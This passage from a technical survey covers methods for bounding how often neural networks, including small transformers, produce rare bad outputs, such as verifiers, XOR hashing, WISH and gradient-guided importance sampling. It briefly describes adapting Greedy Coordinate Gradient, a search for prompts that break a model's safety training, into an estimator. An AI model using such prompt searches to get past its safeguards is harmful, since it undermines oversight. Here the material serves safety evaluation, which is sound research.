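Even if the transformer were binarized, its formula would be very large. If NPAQ's largest formula describes one copy of its largest network, it uses about 70 variables per parameter. At that rate, the transformer would need 7 × 10^12 variables for the prompt. Storing each neuron as a single constraint, as Yang and colleagues do, removes the auxiliary variables, but the constraints would still list about 10^11 inputs in total.

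The XOR constraints would stay short, since a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 2^16 has only 1,600 random bits. But the solver would have to assign all 5 × 10^13 variables to confirm even one known bad prompt, while running the transformer on that prompt takes about 2 × 10^11 arithmetic operations.

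## CountingProVe: a network verifier as the oracle

A neural network verifier works on a trained network without translating it into logic gates. Given a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, it either finds an input in the region that violates the property or proves that there is none. If the property is that a certain output never occurs, the inputs that violate it are the bad inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses verifiers to count violating inputs in networks with real-valued weights, which NPAQ cannot handle. Its approximate counter is called CountingProVe.

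### What a verifier decides

Most verifiers are built for ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A violation is its own certificate, so the problem is in NP. To prove hardness, Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 how to turn any Boolean formula with three terms per clause into a ReLU network. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the network has three kinds of parts:

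- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- The output neuron adds up the clauses, so its value equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold.

If we call that value a violation, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violation. Marzari and colleagues conclude that counting violations is #P-complete.

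To prove that a region has no violations, a verifier bounds the network's output over the whole region. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. These bounds can be loose. For x between 0 and 1, the function max(0, x) − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. If the region is cut in half, the range on each half is only −1/2 to 1/2. CROWN, a widely used method, gives tighter bounds by tracking linear functions of the inputs. When the bounds are inconclusive, complete verifiers divide the region or consider separately the cases where some neuron's sum is positive and negative. This combination of bounding and splitting is known as branch and bound.

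Like SAT solvers, verifiers have no useful bound on their running time. A common test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system. On five of them, the verifier α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds each to find violations in three, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two had none. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) mentions competition problems on which the best verifiers reach no conclusion.

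### Exact counting by splitting

The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violations and whether it contains any inputs that are not violations. A region with no violations adds nothing to the count, and a region with only violations is counted in full. If the region contains both, the counter cuts it in half and treats each half the same way.

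In the paper's small example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. On a grid with steps of 0.01, each input has 101 possible values, so there are 10,201 points. The counter finds violations at 8,951 of them, or 87.7% of the points.

Two questions can settle a large region, but the counter must keep splitting regions along the boundary between good and bad inputs. If each of d inputs can take k values, a boundary across the whole space passes roughly k^(d−1) grid points, or about 10^12 for five inputs with three decimal places.

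Marzari and colleagues tested the counter on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours on those with five or ten. Even the two-input runs were slow compared with checking every input, because two inputs with three decimal places have only about a million combinations, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds.

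### How CountingProVe makes an estimate

Stockmeyer's algorithm would cut the space with XOR constraints, but these suit a verifier badly. A parity condition on the digits of the inputs selects points scattered across the whole space, while a verifier saves time by settling large boxes at once. CountingProVe therefore cuts the space into boxes, using a scheme similar to one that Carla Gomes and colleagues had applied to Boolean formulas in 2007:

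1. Sample points in the current box and keep the violations.
2. Take the next input dimension in turn and cut the box at the median of these violations, so that about half of them lie on each side.
3. Flip a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly. Multiply the count by 2^s, and then by a safety factor 2^-β.
5. Repeat the whole procedure t times and return the smallest result.

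Each violation survives s coin flips with probability 2^-s, so the expected number of survivors is the true count divided by 2^s, and the expected estimate is 2^-β times the true count. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so a single estimate exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^-β. The smallest of t estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(-βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the smallest estimate is a correct lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^-7, or 99.2%.

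The proof holds for uneven cuts, but they weaken the bound. Suppose the first cut divides the 8,951 violations into 4,000 and 4,951, and the algorithm then counts exactly. With the safety factor, each run gives either 7,890 or 9,766. The smallest of 350 estimates is almost certain to be 7,890, which is 12% too low. Small imbalances also compound over many cuts. If each of 45 cuts divides the violations 49 to 51, the smallest of 350 estimates is typically about a third too low.

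The Jerrum–Valiant–Vazirani reduction from sampling to counting also follows a single path, but it measures the fraction of bad inputs on the chosen side, whereas CountingProVe assumes that this fraction is one half. CountingProVe's lower bound is therefore valid even when the samples are poor, but it is not guaranteed to be close to the true value. Marzari and colleagues show that the algorithm can run in polynomial time under suitable settings. This does not conflict with the NP-hardness of estimation, because the algorithm may return zero even when violations exist.

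The experiments also make little use of the verifier. For one two-input network, the algorithm makes 17 cuts before it counts. A grid with three decimal places has about a million points, so only about eight points remain on average after the cuts, and running the network on each of them would work just as well. Replacing one verifier with another did not change the resulting interval.

### Results on ACAS Xu

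Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Marzari and colleagues tested property φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own.

CountingProVe computed intervals for 34 networks at β = 0.02 and t = 350. The lower bounds range from 0 to 2.35% of the inputs, and the upper bounds from 2.50% to 5.22%. The intervals are 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each to compute. The exact counter did not finish on any of these networks within 24 hours.

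Plain sampling would have taken much less computation. By a standard tail bound, about 13,000 random inputs are enough for an interval of this width with 99% confidence, whatever the true rate. CountingProVe's sampling step alone was allowed up to three million points.

### Rare violations

CountingProVe runs the same algorithm on the inputs that satisfy the property to get a lower bound on the safe fraction. It subtracts this bound from 1 to get an upper bound on the violation rate. If a network has no violations and every cut is perfectly even, each estimate of the safe fraction is 2^-0.02, or 98.6%, so the upper bound is 1.38%. An uneven cut can raise a single estimate, but the mean never exceeds 98.6%, and the algorithm keeps the lowest of 350 estimates.

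The published results show this floor. All 45 networks satisfy another ACAS Xu property, φ₃, so the correct violation rate is zero. Marzari and colleagues report intervals for five of them, with upper bounds between 2.26% and 2.88%, and each took more than three and a half hours to compute. One of the 34 networks that supposedly violate φ₂ also has no violations, which α,β-CROWN had proved in 74 seconds. CountingProVe took 245 minutes to place that network's violation rate between 0 and 2.54%.

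A larger β makes the effect easier to see. On a network with a true rate of 55.22%, five runs with β = 1.5 gave an interval from 19.39% to 84.35%. The safety factor accounts for almost all of this width, since perfectly even cuts would still have given 19.52% to 84.17%.

Reducing β lowers the floor, but the algorithm then needs more runs for the same confidence. An upper bound of 10^-12 requires β of about 1.4 × 10^-12 and nearly 5 × 10^12 runs. Plain sampling establishes the same bound with exactly the same number of inputs, provided all of them are good, because if the violation rate were above 1 − 2^-β, the chance of drawing t good inputs in a row would be less than 2^(-βt), which is also CountingProVe's failure probability. At the published settings, 350 random inputs without a violation would therefore give an upper bound of 1.38%, lower than any that CountingProVe reported.

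The lower bound has no such floor, since the safety factor reduces it by only 1.4%. Its weakness is the sampling step. If p = 2^-40, the chance that three million uniform samples contain a bad input is less than three in a million. When the samples contain too few bad inputs, CountingProVe uses the ones it has or cuts at random. A random cut may leave all the bad inputs on one side, and half of the runs then end with a count of zero, so the smallest of 350 results is almost certainly zero. The smallest positive lower bound reported for ACAS Xu was 0.10%.

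A verifier could supply bad inputs that sampling misses, and the lower bound would remain valid no matter how the algorithm chose its cuts. But the verifier may return any bad input, and a few unrepresentative ones would give a poor estimate of the median.

### Bounding the probability from both sides

The exact counter's splitting is useful even if it never finishes. PV, the tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024), starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of an output. It repeatedly splits the most probable undecided boxes of inputs and bounds the network's output on each piece. If every input in a piece gives the output, PV adds the probability of that piece to the lower bound. If none does, PV subtracts it from the upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the program stops, with no failure probability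 δ. The inputs need not be uniform, as long as the probability of a box is easy to compute.

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes, so an upper bound of 10^-12 requires proving that almost the entire input space is safe. This can take far fewer than 10^12 steps. If the bad inputs fill a single box of probability 2^-40 and the output bounds are tight, about 40 halvings can isolate it, much as a search with an NP oracle finds a bad input bit by bit. If the boundary of the bad region runs across the whole space, halving the gap takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes for d inputs. The running time depends on the shape of the bad region and the tightness of the output bounds, and only indirectly on p.

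PV is much faster than earlier tools. It averaged 21 seconds on a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, while its predecessor SpaceScanner averaged 33 minutes. On a new fairness benchmark with one to eight inputs and networks of up to 10,000 neurons, it solved seven of eight problems within an hour. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors, which would matter for rare outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^-8 apart.

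In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully. They sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, fit a regression tree to them, and use the tree's leaves as boxes. CROWN then checks each box, so poor samples can slow the method but cannot make its bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, this took 47 to 386 seconds and left the lower and upper bounds 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart. For one network, the bounds on the violation probability are 0.0047% and 3.8%, which differ by a factor of about 800. Li and colleagues stopped cutting any box whose probability was below 10^-5, so the gap for this network consists of at least 3,800 boxes, any of which could contain bad inputs. On a rocket landing controller with nine inputs, they stopped at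 10^-3, and the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

Cutting the input space becomes impractical when there are many inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. Each split creates one case where a neuron's sum is negative and one where it is not, so the neuron is linear in both. Linear bounds on the network then turn the probability of each case into the probability that a random input satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

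BaB-prob handled images with 3,072 input values and fully connected networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 12.6 million weights. On CIFAR-10, the version that did better on such networks solved every problem at this size, in 7 seconds on average. On handwritten digits, it solved 57% within the two-minute limit. Splitting on neurons is less effective when there are few inputs. On ACAS Xu, BaB-prob solved 48% of the problems, while PV solved 92%.

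Wang and Tsiotras asked only whether a network gives the desired result with probability at least 95%, which is far from estimating a rare output. They estimated the probability of each case by random sampling, because exact calculation is slow in many dimensions. Their bounds therefore hold with high confidence instead of certainty. For a rare output, this approach again needs as many samples as plain sampling.

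### Accepting an absolute error

Other recent methods do not use a complete verifier. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) studies networks that choose actions using a memory of past observations. Its tool, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to identify which memory states can occur, samples states that the classifier accepts, and measures how often they lead to an undesired action.

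In the main example, the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the truth with 99.9% confidence. The classifier's measured error accounts for one point, uncertainty about that error for two, and sampling error for the other two. Keeping each of the last two within its two-point limit requires about 10,400 samples. In one navigation task, RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 0.79% with a possible error of 2.61 points, so the true rate could be zero.

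Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations would need very large samples. This is a limitation of sampling, since the number of queries in Stockmeyer's algorithm does not depend on p, but they attribute it to the difficulty of the counting problem itself. Larger samples would also not be enough for RNN-ProVe, because its total error can never be smaller than the classifier's error.

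*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to propose boxes that seem to contain only inputs with a chosen output. It tests each box with random samples and accepts the box if every sample has that output. If about 1,400 samples all have it, then with 99.9% confidence so does at least 99.5% of the box. This guarantee is about a fraction of the box, so it would be just as useful for a box of probability 10^-12. But the trees learn from samples of the whole input region, which would almost never include a point from such a box.

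The smallest failure probabilities that these counting methods ruled out are all above 1%:

| Method | Largest network tested, by hidden layers | Most inputs | Lowest upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe (Marzari and colleagues) | 6 layers of 50 neurons | 10 | 2.26% |
| Regression-tree boxes (Li and colleagues) | 6 layers of 50 neurons | 9 | 1.35% |
| BaB-prob (Wang and Tsiotras) | 10 fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 5% (the threshold tested) |
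| RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini) | recurrent layer of 32 units | not comparable | 2.4% |

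## Search that can miss solutions: which bounds survive

Unlike SAT solvers and complete verifiers, most search programs prove nothing when they fail. A local search, for example, starts from a random input and changes a few bits at a time, and it can miss bad inputs that exist. A complete solver that reaches its time limit also proves nothing. But anyone can verify a returned input by running f on it and checking the parities, whatever program found it. A search that may miss solutions therefore still supports half of Stockmeyer's theorem, the lower bound on the number of bad inputs.

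### A lower bound from any search

Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman (2006) introduced MBound in *Model Counting*, seven years before ApproxMC. In each of t trials, MBound adds s fresh random XOR constraints to a formula and runs a SAT solver on the result. If the solver finds a solution in every trial, MBound reports that the formula has more than 2^(s−1) solutions.

Suppose that 10 independent trials with 40 constraints each yield a bad input. Then there are at least 2^39 bad inputs, except with probability below 2^-10:

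1. If there were fewer than 2^39, the expected number of survivors in a cell would be less than 2^39 / 2^40 = 1/2.
2. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a cell contains any survivor would then be less than 1/2.
3. No search can find a survivor in an empty cell, so each trial would succeed with probability below 1/2, and all ten with probability below 2^-10, or about one in a thousand.

The argument holds for a search of any quality. A poor search gives a weaker bound or none at all, but it does not make a false bound more likely.

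More generally, a trial with s constraints succeeds with probability at most |S|/2^s, where S is the set of bad inputs, so there are at least 2^s times the success probability bad inputs. If a search succeeds in 1% of cells with 50 constraints, there are at least 2^50/100, or about 10^13, bad inputs. With a limited number of trials, the observed success rate may be high by chance, so the bound holds only with some confidence. For 15 successes in 20 trials, Gomes and colleagues guarantee the bound 2^(s−1) with only 66% confidence and 2^(s−2) with 99.8%. Their tail bound is loose, and an exact binomial calculation gives 97.9% confidence for 2^(s−1).

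The number of trials must be fixed in advance, and the analysis must include the failures. If f had only 2^30 bad inputs, then with 40 constraints about one cell in a thousand would contain a bad input. Running 10,000 trials would yield about ten successes on average, and reporting only those would seem to prove a lower bound 512 times the true count.

The bound holds even with short parity constraints, although they can invalidate ApproxMC's estimates. Markov's inequality requires only that each bad input satisfy each constraint with probability 1/2, which is true of a random parity constraint on any number of bits. If similar inputs tend to satisfy the constraints together, more cells are empty and the bound is weaker, but still valid.

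Gomes and colleagues relied on this for problems that long constraints made too hard to solve. One problem was to color every connection between 23 points red or blue so that no four points are connected entirely in red and no five entirely in blue. A solver took about 30 seconds to find one coloring. With 65 constraints of four or five variables each, seven successful trials took under two hours and gave a lower bound of 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19, colorings with 99% confidence. An exact counter had found about 190,000 after 12 hours. On two formulas with known counts, MBound's lower bounds were below the true counts by factors of about 5 and 18.

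A variant called Hybrid-MBound uses fewer constraints and counts the solutions in each cell exactly. It multiplies the smallest count by 2^(s−1), which gives a lower bound by the same inequality. CountingProVe's lower bound has the same proof, with boxes instead of XOR constraints.

### An upper bound needs empty cells

Now suppose that ten cells with 40 constraints each are empty. If there were at least 2^41 bad inputs, each cell would contain at least two on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, each cell would be empty with probability at most 1/2, so all ten would be empty with probability at most 2^-10. So there are fewer than 2^41 bad inputs, with the same confidence as before.

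Unlike the lower bound, this argument requires pairwise independent constraints, which in practice means long XORs, and a proof that the cells are empty. A solver that completes its search can provide that proof, as with ApproxMC, but an incomplete search that finds no solution doesn't prove that a cell is empty.

Treating failed searches as proof that no solutions exist lowers the estimate. The earlier function has 100 random bits and 2^60 bad inputs. Suppose a search always succeeds with up to 45 constraints and never with more. Ten successes at 45 constraints correctly show that there are at least 2^44 bad inputs. But a counter that treats the failures beyond 45 constraints as proof reports about 2^45 bad inputs, so it estimates p as 2^-55 instead of 2^-40, which is too low by a factor of 32,768.

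Repetition helps only if the misses are random. If each run has an independent 50% chance of missing the solutions in a cell, the chance that all ten runs on that cell miss them is less than one in a thousand. If the search never finds a certain kind of bad input, more runs don't help, and neither does taking a median, since all the errors are in the same direction.

### When the method counts only findable inputs

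A flawed search can still be used to estimate the number of bad inputs it can find if there is a fixed set F of such inputs and the search succeeds on a cell exactly when the cell contains a member of F, whatever the constraints are. Random constraints halve F as they do any other fixed set, so the earlier proofs apply with F in place of S. The method then bounds the size of F from above and below, but only the lower bound also applies to S.

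A search that ignores the constraints satisfies this assumption. It could list bad inputs first and then check which of them are in the cell. But then one could count the list directly, without using the constraints. Hashing is useful when F is too large to list, and the search must then look for solutions inside each cell. The constraints can change which inputs such a search is able to find.

Adding short constraints can make the search easier, because they let the solver deduce more values from each guess. Gomes and colleagues considered ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 140 into five groups so that no group contains the sum of two of its members. Without added constraints, their solver found no solution in about 12 hours. With 27 added constraints, averaging nine variables each, it solved the problem often enough to prove in under five hours that there are at least 67 million solutions.

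Long constraints usually have the opposite effect. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, used the solver CryptoMiniSat to estimate the number of completed Sudoku grids. Once the first 3 × 3 block is fixed, about 2^54 grids remain. The solver found a grid satisfying 52 random constraints in 60% of attempts, and one satisfying 53 in 45%. A slightly stronger form of Chebyshev's inequality shows that a cell with μ expected solutions is nonempty with probability at least μ/(1 + μ), so a perfect oracle would have succeeded at least 80% of the time with 52 constraints and 67% with 53.

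The solver apparently missed at least a quarter of the nonempty cells at 52 constraints and nearly a third at 53. A fixed set F containing about a third of the grids could produce the same success rates, so they do not show whether the constraints changed which grids the solver could find. Ermon and colleagues took 52 as the last level at which most searches succeeded, which gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10^21 grids, while the true number is 6.7 × 10^21. With a perfect oracle, most searches would still have succeeded at 54 constraints, so the missed solutions account for the fourfold underestimate.

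### WISH: finding the heaviest input

MBound counts all inputs equally, but real inputs have different probabilities. To account for this, one can count strings of coin flips, as before, or give each bad input x a weight w(x) equal to its probability and each good input a weight of zero. The weights then sum to W = p. Ermon and colleagues estimate such sums with an algorithm called WISH, which uses an optimizer to find the heaviest input that survives i XOR constraints, rather than checking whether any bad input survives.

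Imagine all 2^n inputs in order of weight, with the heaviest first, and let bᵢ be the weight of input number 2^i. These n + 1 weights determine W to within a factor of 2. Suppose that n = 3 and the weights are 8, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 22. The first, second, fourth and eighth weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Replacing each of the other weights by the next of these values gives

b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃ = 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20,

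which cannot exceed the true sum. Rounding up to the preceding value gives 8 + 8 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 32, which cannot be below it.

WISH estimates bᵢ with i random constraints, which leave one of the 2^i heaviest inputs on average. The heaviest survivor should therefore have a weight close to bᵢ. Among the 2^(i+2) heaviest inputs, four survive on average, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least one survives with probability at least 3/4. Among the 2^(i−2) heaviest, the average is 1/4, so by Markov's inequality none survives with probability at least 3/4. WISH repeats the optimization T times with fresh constraints and takes the median, Mᵢ, which almost always lies between bᵢ₊₂ and bᵢ₋₂. It then outputs

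M₀ + M₁ + 2M₂ + 4M₃ + … + 2^(n−1) Mₙ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is within a factor of 16 of W. If all bad inputs have the same weight, the medians show only whether any bad input survives. In the example with 2^60 bad inputs of probability 2^-100 each, exact values of bᵢ would give 2^-100 × (1 + 1 + 2 + … + 2^59) = 2^-40, which is correct.

The number of optimization calls is of order n log n × log(1/δ). With the constant in the published proof, n = 100 and δ = 0.2 require about 178,000 calls. The probabilities of 3/4 above are better than the 5/9 in that proof and reduce this to 56 repetitions per level, or about 5,600 calls. Many of these are still unnecessary, because the values bᵢ never increase and two nearly equal ones therefore closely bound all those between them. AdaWISH, from *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019), chooses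 its levels adaptively and matches the quality of WISH while avoiding the vast majority of the calls.

As with Stockmeyer's algorithm, joining copies of the problem reduces the error. Four copies cut the error factor from 16 to 2. Getting the error down to 10% takes 30 copies, which turns a problem with 100 variables into one with 3,000.

### Suboptimal answers and relaxations

An optimizer often finds a good input without proving that it is the best. The resulting medians can only be too low, so WISH's output divided by 16 is still a lower bound on W with probability 1 − δ. Running the optimizer longer can only raise this bound. If every answer is known to be within a factor L of the best, the output is within a factor of 16L of W. But knowing L requires proving an upper limit on the weight of the inputs that the optimizer has not examined.

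Ermon and colleagues tested both situations. In one experiment, every pair of up to 60 binary variables interacted, and checking all the settings was feasible only up to about 25 variables. Using 642 cores, their optimizer proved all its answers optimal within its eight-hour limit. In another experiment, with 100 variables on a grid and a 15-minute limit, the optimizer returned some answers without proving them optimal. The estimates were still mostly accurate, but worse for models in which the terms with about 50 constraints contributed most. Optimization problems with that many constraints were often the hardest, and timeouts on them can make the estimate much too low.

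A relaxation replaces a maximization problem with an easier one whose maximum is at least as large, for example by letting each bit take any value between 0 and 1. If WISH uses the relaxed maxima in place of the true ones, 16 times its output is an upper bound on W with probability 1 − δ. Many optimizers compute such values as they run, so stopping one early can give both a lower and an upper bound.

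For a rare output, the upper bound may be useless. Suppose the relaxation treats each constraint separately and accepts any average of assignments that satisfy it. Setting every bit to 1/2 then satisfies every XOR of two or more bits and every clause with two or more terms. If all the constraints are of this kind, the relaxation cannot rule out a survivor at any level, and the upper bound on p is above 1. The optimizer has to fix some bits and solve the relaxation again for each case, which becomes a complete search as it fixes more bits.

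Some relaxations bound the whole sum without any XOR constraints. One of these, tree-reweighted belief propagation, gives an upper bound on W. Ermon and colleagues compared it and other methods with WISH. In the experiment with up to 60 variables, the results of those methods fell well outside WISH's guaranteed interval when there were more than 25 variables.

### Proving the size of a set to someone else

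The same asymmetry appears in interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, describe as a conversation between two parties. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. The verifier has limited power and can toss coins. Goldwasser and Sipser devised a protocol by which the prover can convince the verifier that a set is large. To show that there are at least 2^40 bad inputs, the two parties repeat these steps:

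1. The verifier draws 41 random XOR constraints and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover returns a bad input that satisfies them all.
3. The verifier runs f on this input and checks the parities.

*Lecture 20* (2025), course notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, proves that a survivor exists with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 if there are at least 2^40 bad inputs, and with probability at most 1/4 if there are at most 2^39. About 600 rounds distinguish these rates with less than a 1% chance of error. The protocol is essentially MBound with a prover in place of the solver. Neither a dishonest prover nor a search that misses solutions can find a survivor in an empty cell.

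Someone who has collected many bad inputs can prove a lower bound on their number with less work. In *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments*, Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues (2024) designed proofs for blockchain signatures in which the proof contains only a few members of a large collection. Someone with a million bad inputs could show about 135 of them and convince a verifier that they have more than half a million, with an error probability of 2^-128.

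Showing that a set is small is harder, because the prover could withhold some of its members. Haitner, Mahmoody-Ghidary and Xiao (2009), in *A constant-round public-coin protocol for sampling with size, and applications*, give the example of a prover who falsely claims that no input of a function produces a certain output, which the verifier cannot check. They also describe two ways around the problem, but neither helps with rare outputs.

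The first, due to William Aiello and Johan Håstad, requires the verifier to hold a secret random member of the set. Suppose the prover claims that there are at most 2^40 bad inputs. The verifier hashes a secret bad input to 45 bits, sends the hash function and the result, and asks the prover to identify the input. If the claim is true, other bad inputs rarely share the hash value, and the prover succeeds at least 96% of the time. If there are 2^50 bad inputs, about 32 share each value, and the prover succeeds with probability at most 1/32. But the verifier first needs a random bad input that the prover has not seen. Drawing inputs until one is bad takes 1/p draws on average, and the oracle was meant to avoid that many draws.

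The second way is to show that a related count is large. If a function on n bits sends exactly k inputs to each output it produces, it has 2^n/k outputs, so proving that there are many outputs proves that k is small. Proving that there are many good inputs similarly bounds the number of bad ones, but the estimate must be very precise when bad inputs are rare. If 2^60 of 2^100 inputs are bad, they are a 2^-40 fraction of the total, so an estimate of the number of good inputs would need a relative error of about 2^-40. Stockmeyer's method would then need on the order of 2^40 copies of the formula.

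A general protocol for proving upper bounds probably does not exist, at least with a fixed number of rounds and coin tosses that the prover can see. Such a protocol could prove that any unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignments. Haitner and colleagues note that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

Böhler, Glaßer and Meister (2002), in *Error-bounded probabilistic computations between MA and AM*, studied the corresponding class of decision problems, which they call SBP. In these problems, a count is either clearly above or clearly below a known threshold, and the answer is "yes" if it is above. Every problem in SBP has a protocol of the same kind as Goldwasser and Sipser's. But Böhler and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which SBP is not closed under complement, so exchanging "yes" and "no" can take a problem out of the class. A proof that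 showing a count is below the threshold is as easy as showing it is above would therefore need techniques that fail relative to this oracle.

The difference also matters when choosing a design. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) uses XOR constraints to decide, for example, which roads to strengthen against seasonal disruption. Its solver looks for a plan together with scenarios that show the plan does well often enough. A similar search for network weights that make bad inputs rare would need proofs that cells contain no bad inputs, which examples cannot provide.

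### Safety claims are upper bounds

A claim that a model is safe is usually a claim that some bad output is rare, which is an upper bound on p. Suppose a developer claims that p is at most 10^-12 for a function with 100 random bits, which means at most about 2^60.1 bad inputs. A critic can refute this with an incomplete search, because ten successes in ten trials with 62 constraints show that there are at least 2^61 bad inputs, and hence that p is at least 1.8 × 10^-12. The developer could support the claim by proving that ten cells with 59 long constraints are empty, which would put p below 9.1 × 10^-13, but ten failed searches would not establish that bound because an incomplete search can miss solutions.

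Failed searches support an upper bound on p only with an assumption about how often the search misses solutions. If p were at least 2^-40 and the search found a bad input in at least half of the nonempty cells with 59 constraints, 25 failures in a row would have a probability below 0.1%. The assumption must hold for the particular function and number of constraints, so a high success rate on other functions, or on the same function with fewer constraints, does not establish it. Gradient-guided search on language models has the same limitation.

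## Small transformers: gradient-guided search as the oracle

Complete search does not scale to language models, so researchers look for bad inputs using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the prompt would change the output. In a 2024 experiment, published at ICLR in 2025, Wu and Hilton tested whether this search finds enough bad inputs to estimate the probability of a rare output. They compared it with methods that don't look for bad inputs.

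### The task

The models were transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Wu and Hilton took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the models were deterministic and only the prompt was random. The goal is to estimate the probability p that the model outputs a particular token, the target, on a random prompt.

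The prompts came from eight distributions, from hexadecimal strings to English words in random order. They were 21 to 34 tokens long, and the tokens at different positions were independent.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They picked up to 256 targets per distribution with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many calls per run, plain sampling would hit a target of probability 10^-9 in about one run out of 15,000.

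### Two ways to search with gradients

Both search methods are forms of importance sampling. They weight each hit x drawn from the proposal distribution q by D(x)/q(x), where D(x) is the prompt's original probability.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each token separately. At position i, it draws token v with probability

qᵢ(v) proportional to Dᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

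The score sᵢ(v) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to token v at position i, which approximates how much that token raises the logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the token probabilities. At T = 1, if one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

The gradients should be averaged over prompts from q, but q depends on those gradients. ITGIS therefore starts with all scores at zero, draws 256 prompts, updates the scores using the gradients at those prompts, and draws the next 256 prompts from the updated q. After 256 rounds, it averages the estimates from all the batches.

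Because ITGIS treats positions independently, it cannot favour combinations of tokens. For example, if the target appears only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps much.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead weights each prompt by the target's logit on the whole prompt, L(x):

q(x) = D(x) × exp(L(x)/T) / Z.

The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it directly would require running the model on every possible prompt, but a random walk can sample from q without knowing Z. Each step of the walk works as follows:

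1. Choose a random position i in the current prompt x and compute the gradient of the target's logit there.
2. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) × exp(gᵥ/T), where gᵥ is the gradient for v. Call the new prompt x′.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, r), where r = q(x′)φ(x|x′) / (q(x)φ(x′|x)) and φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.

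Z cancels in the ratio r. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement rule from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that finds prompts that break a model's safety training. They note that any such attack can be turned into an importance sampler if the ratio D(x)/q(x) can be computed. MHIS runs 32 walks at once, discards the first 1,024 steps of each and records the next 2,048.

The weights still contain Z, since D(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−L(x)/T). But q(x) × exp(−L(x)/T) = D(x)/Z, and the original probabilities D(x) add up to 1, so the average of exp(−L(x)/T) over prompts from q is exactly 1/Z. The recorded prompts therefore also provide an estimate of Z. Substituting it gives

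estimate of p = (sum of exp(−L(x)/T) over the recorded hits) / (sum of exp(−L(x)/T) over all recorded prompts).

Suppose T = 1 and the target's logit is 10 on bad prompts and 0 on all others. If half of the recorded prompts are bad, the estimate is e^-10 / (e^-10 + 1), or about 4.5 × 10^-5. The walk must also visit ordinary prompts, because if it recorded only bad ones, the formula's two sums would be equal and the estimate would be 1.

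ITGIS gives a lower bound on the true probability p even when its search misses most of the bad prompts. Its estimate has the right expected value, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 100p at most 1% of the time. An estimate of 10^-7 therefore shows with 99% confidence that p is at least 10^-9. MHIS has no such guarantee unless the walk has run long enough, because a walk that stays among bad prompts gives an estimate that is too high.

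### Two ways to extrapolate from activations

The other two methods run the model on random prompts and extrapolate from its internal values, or activations.

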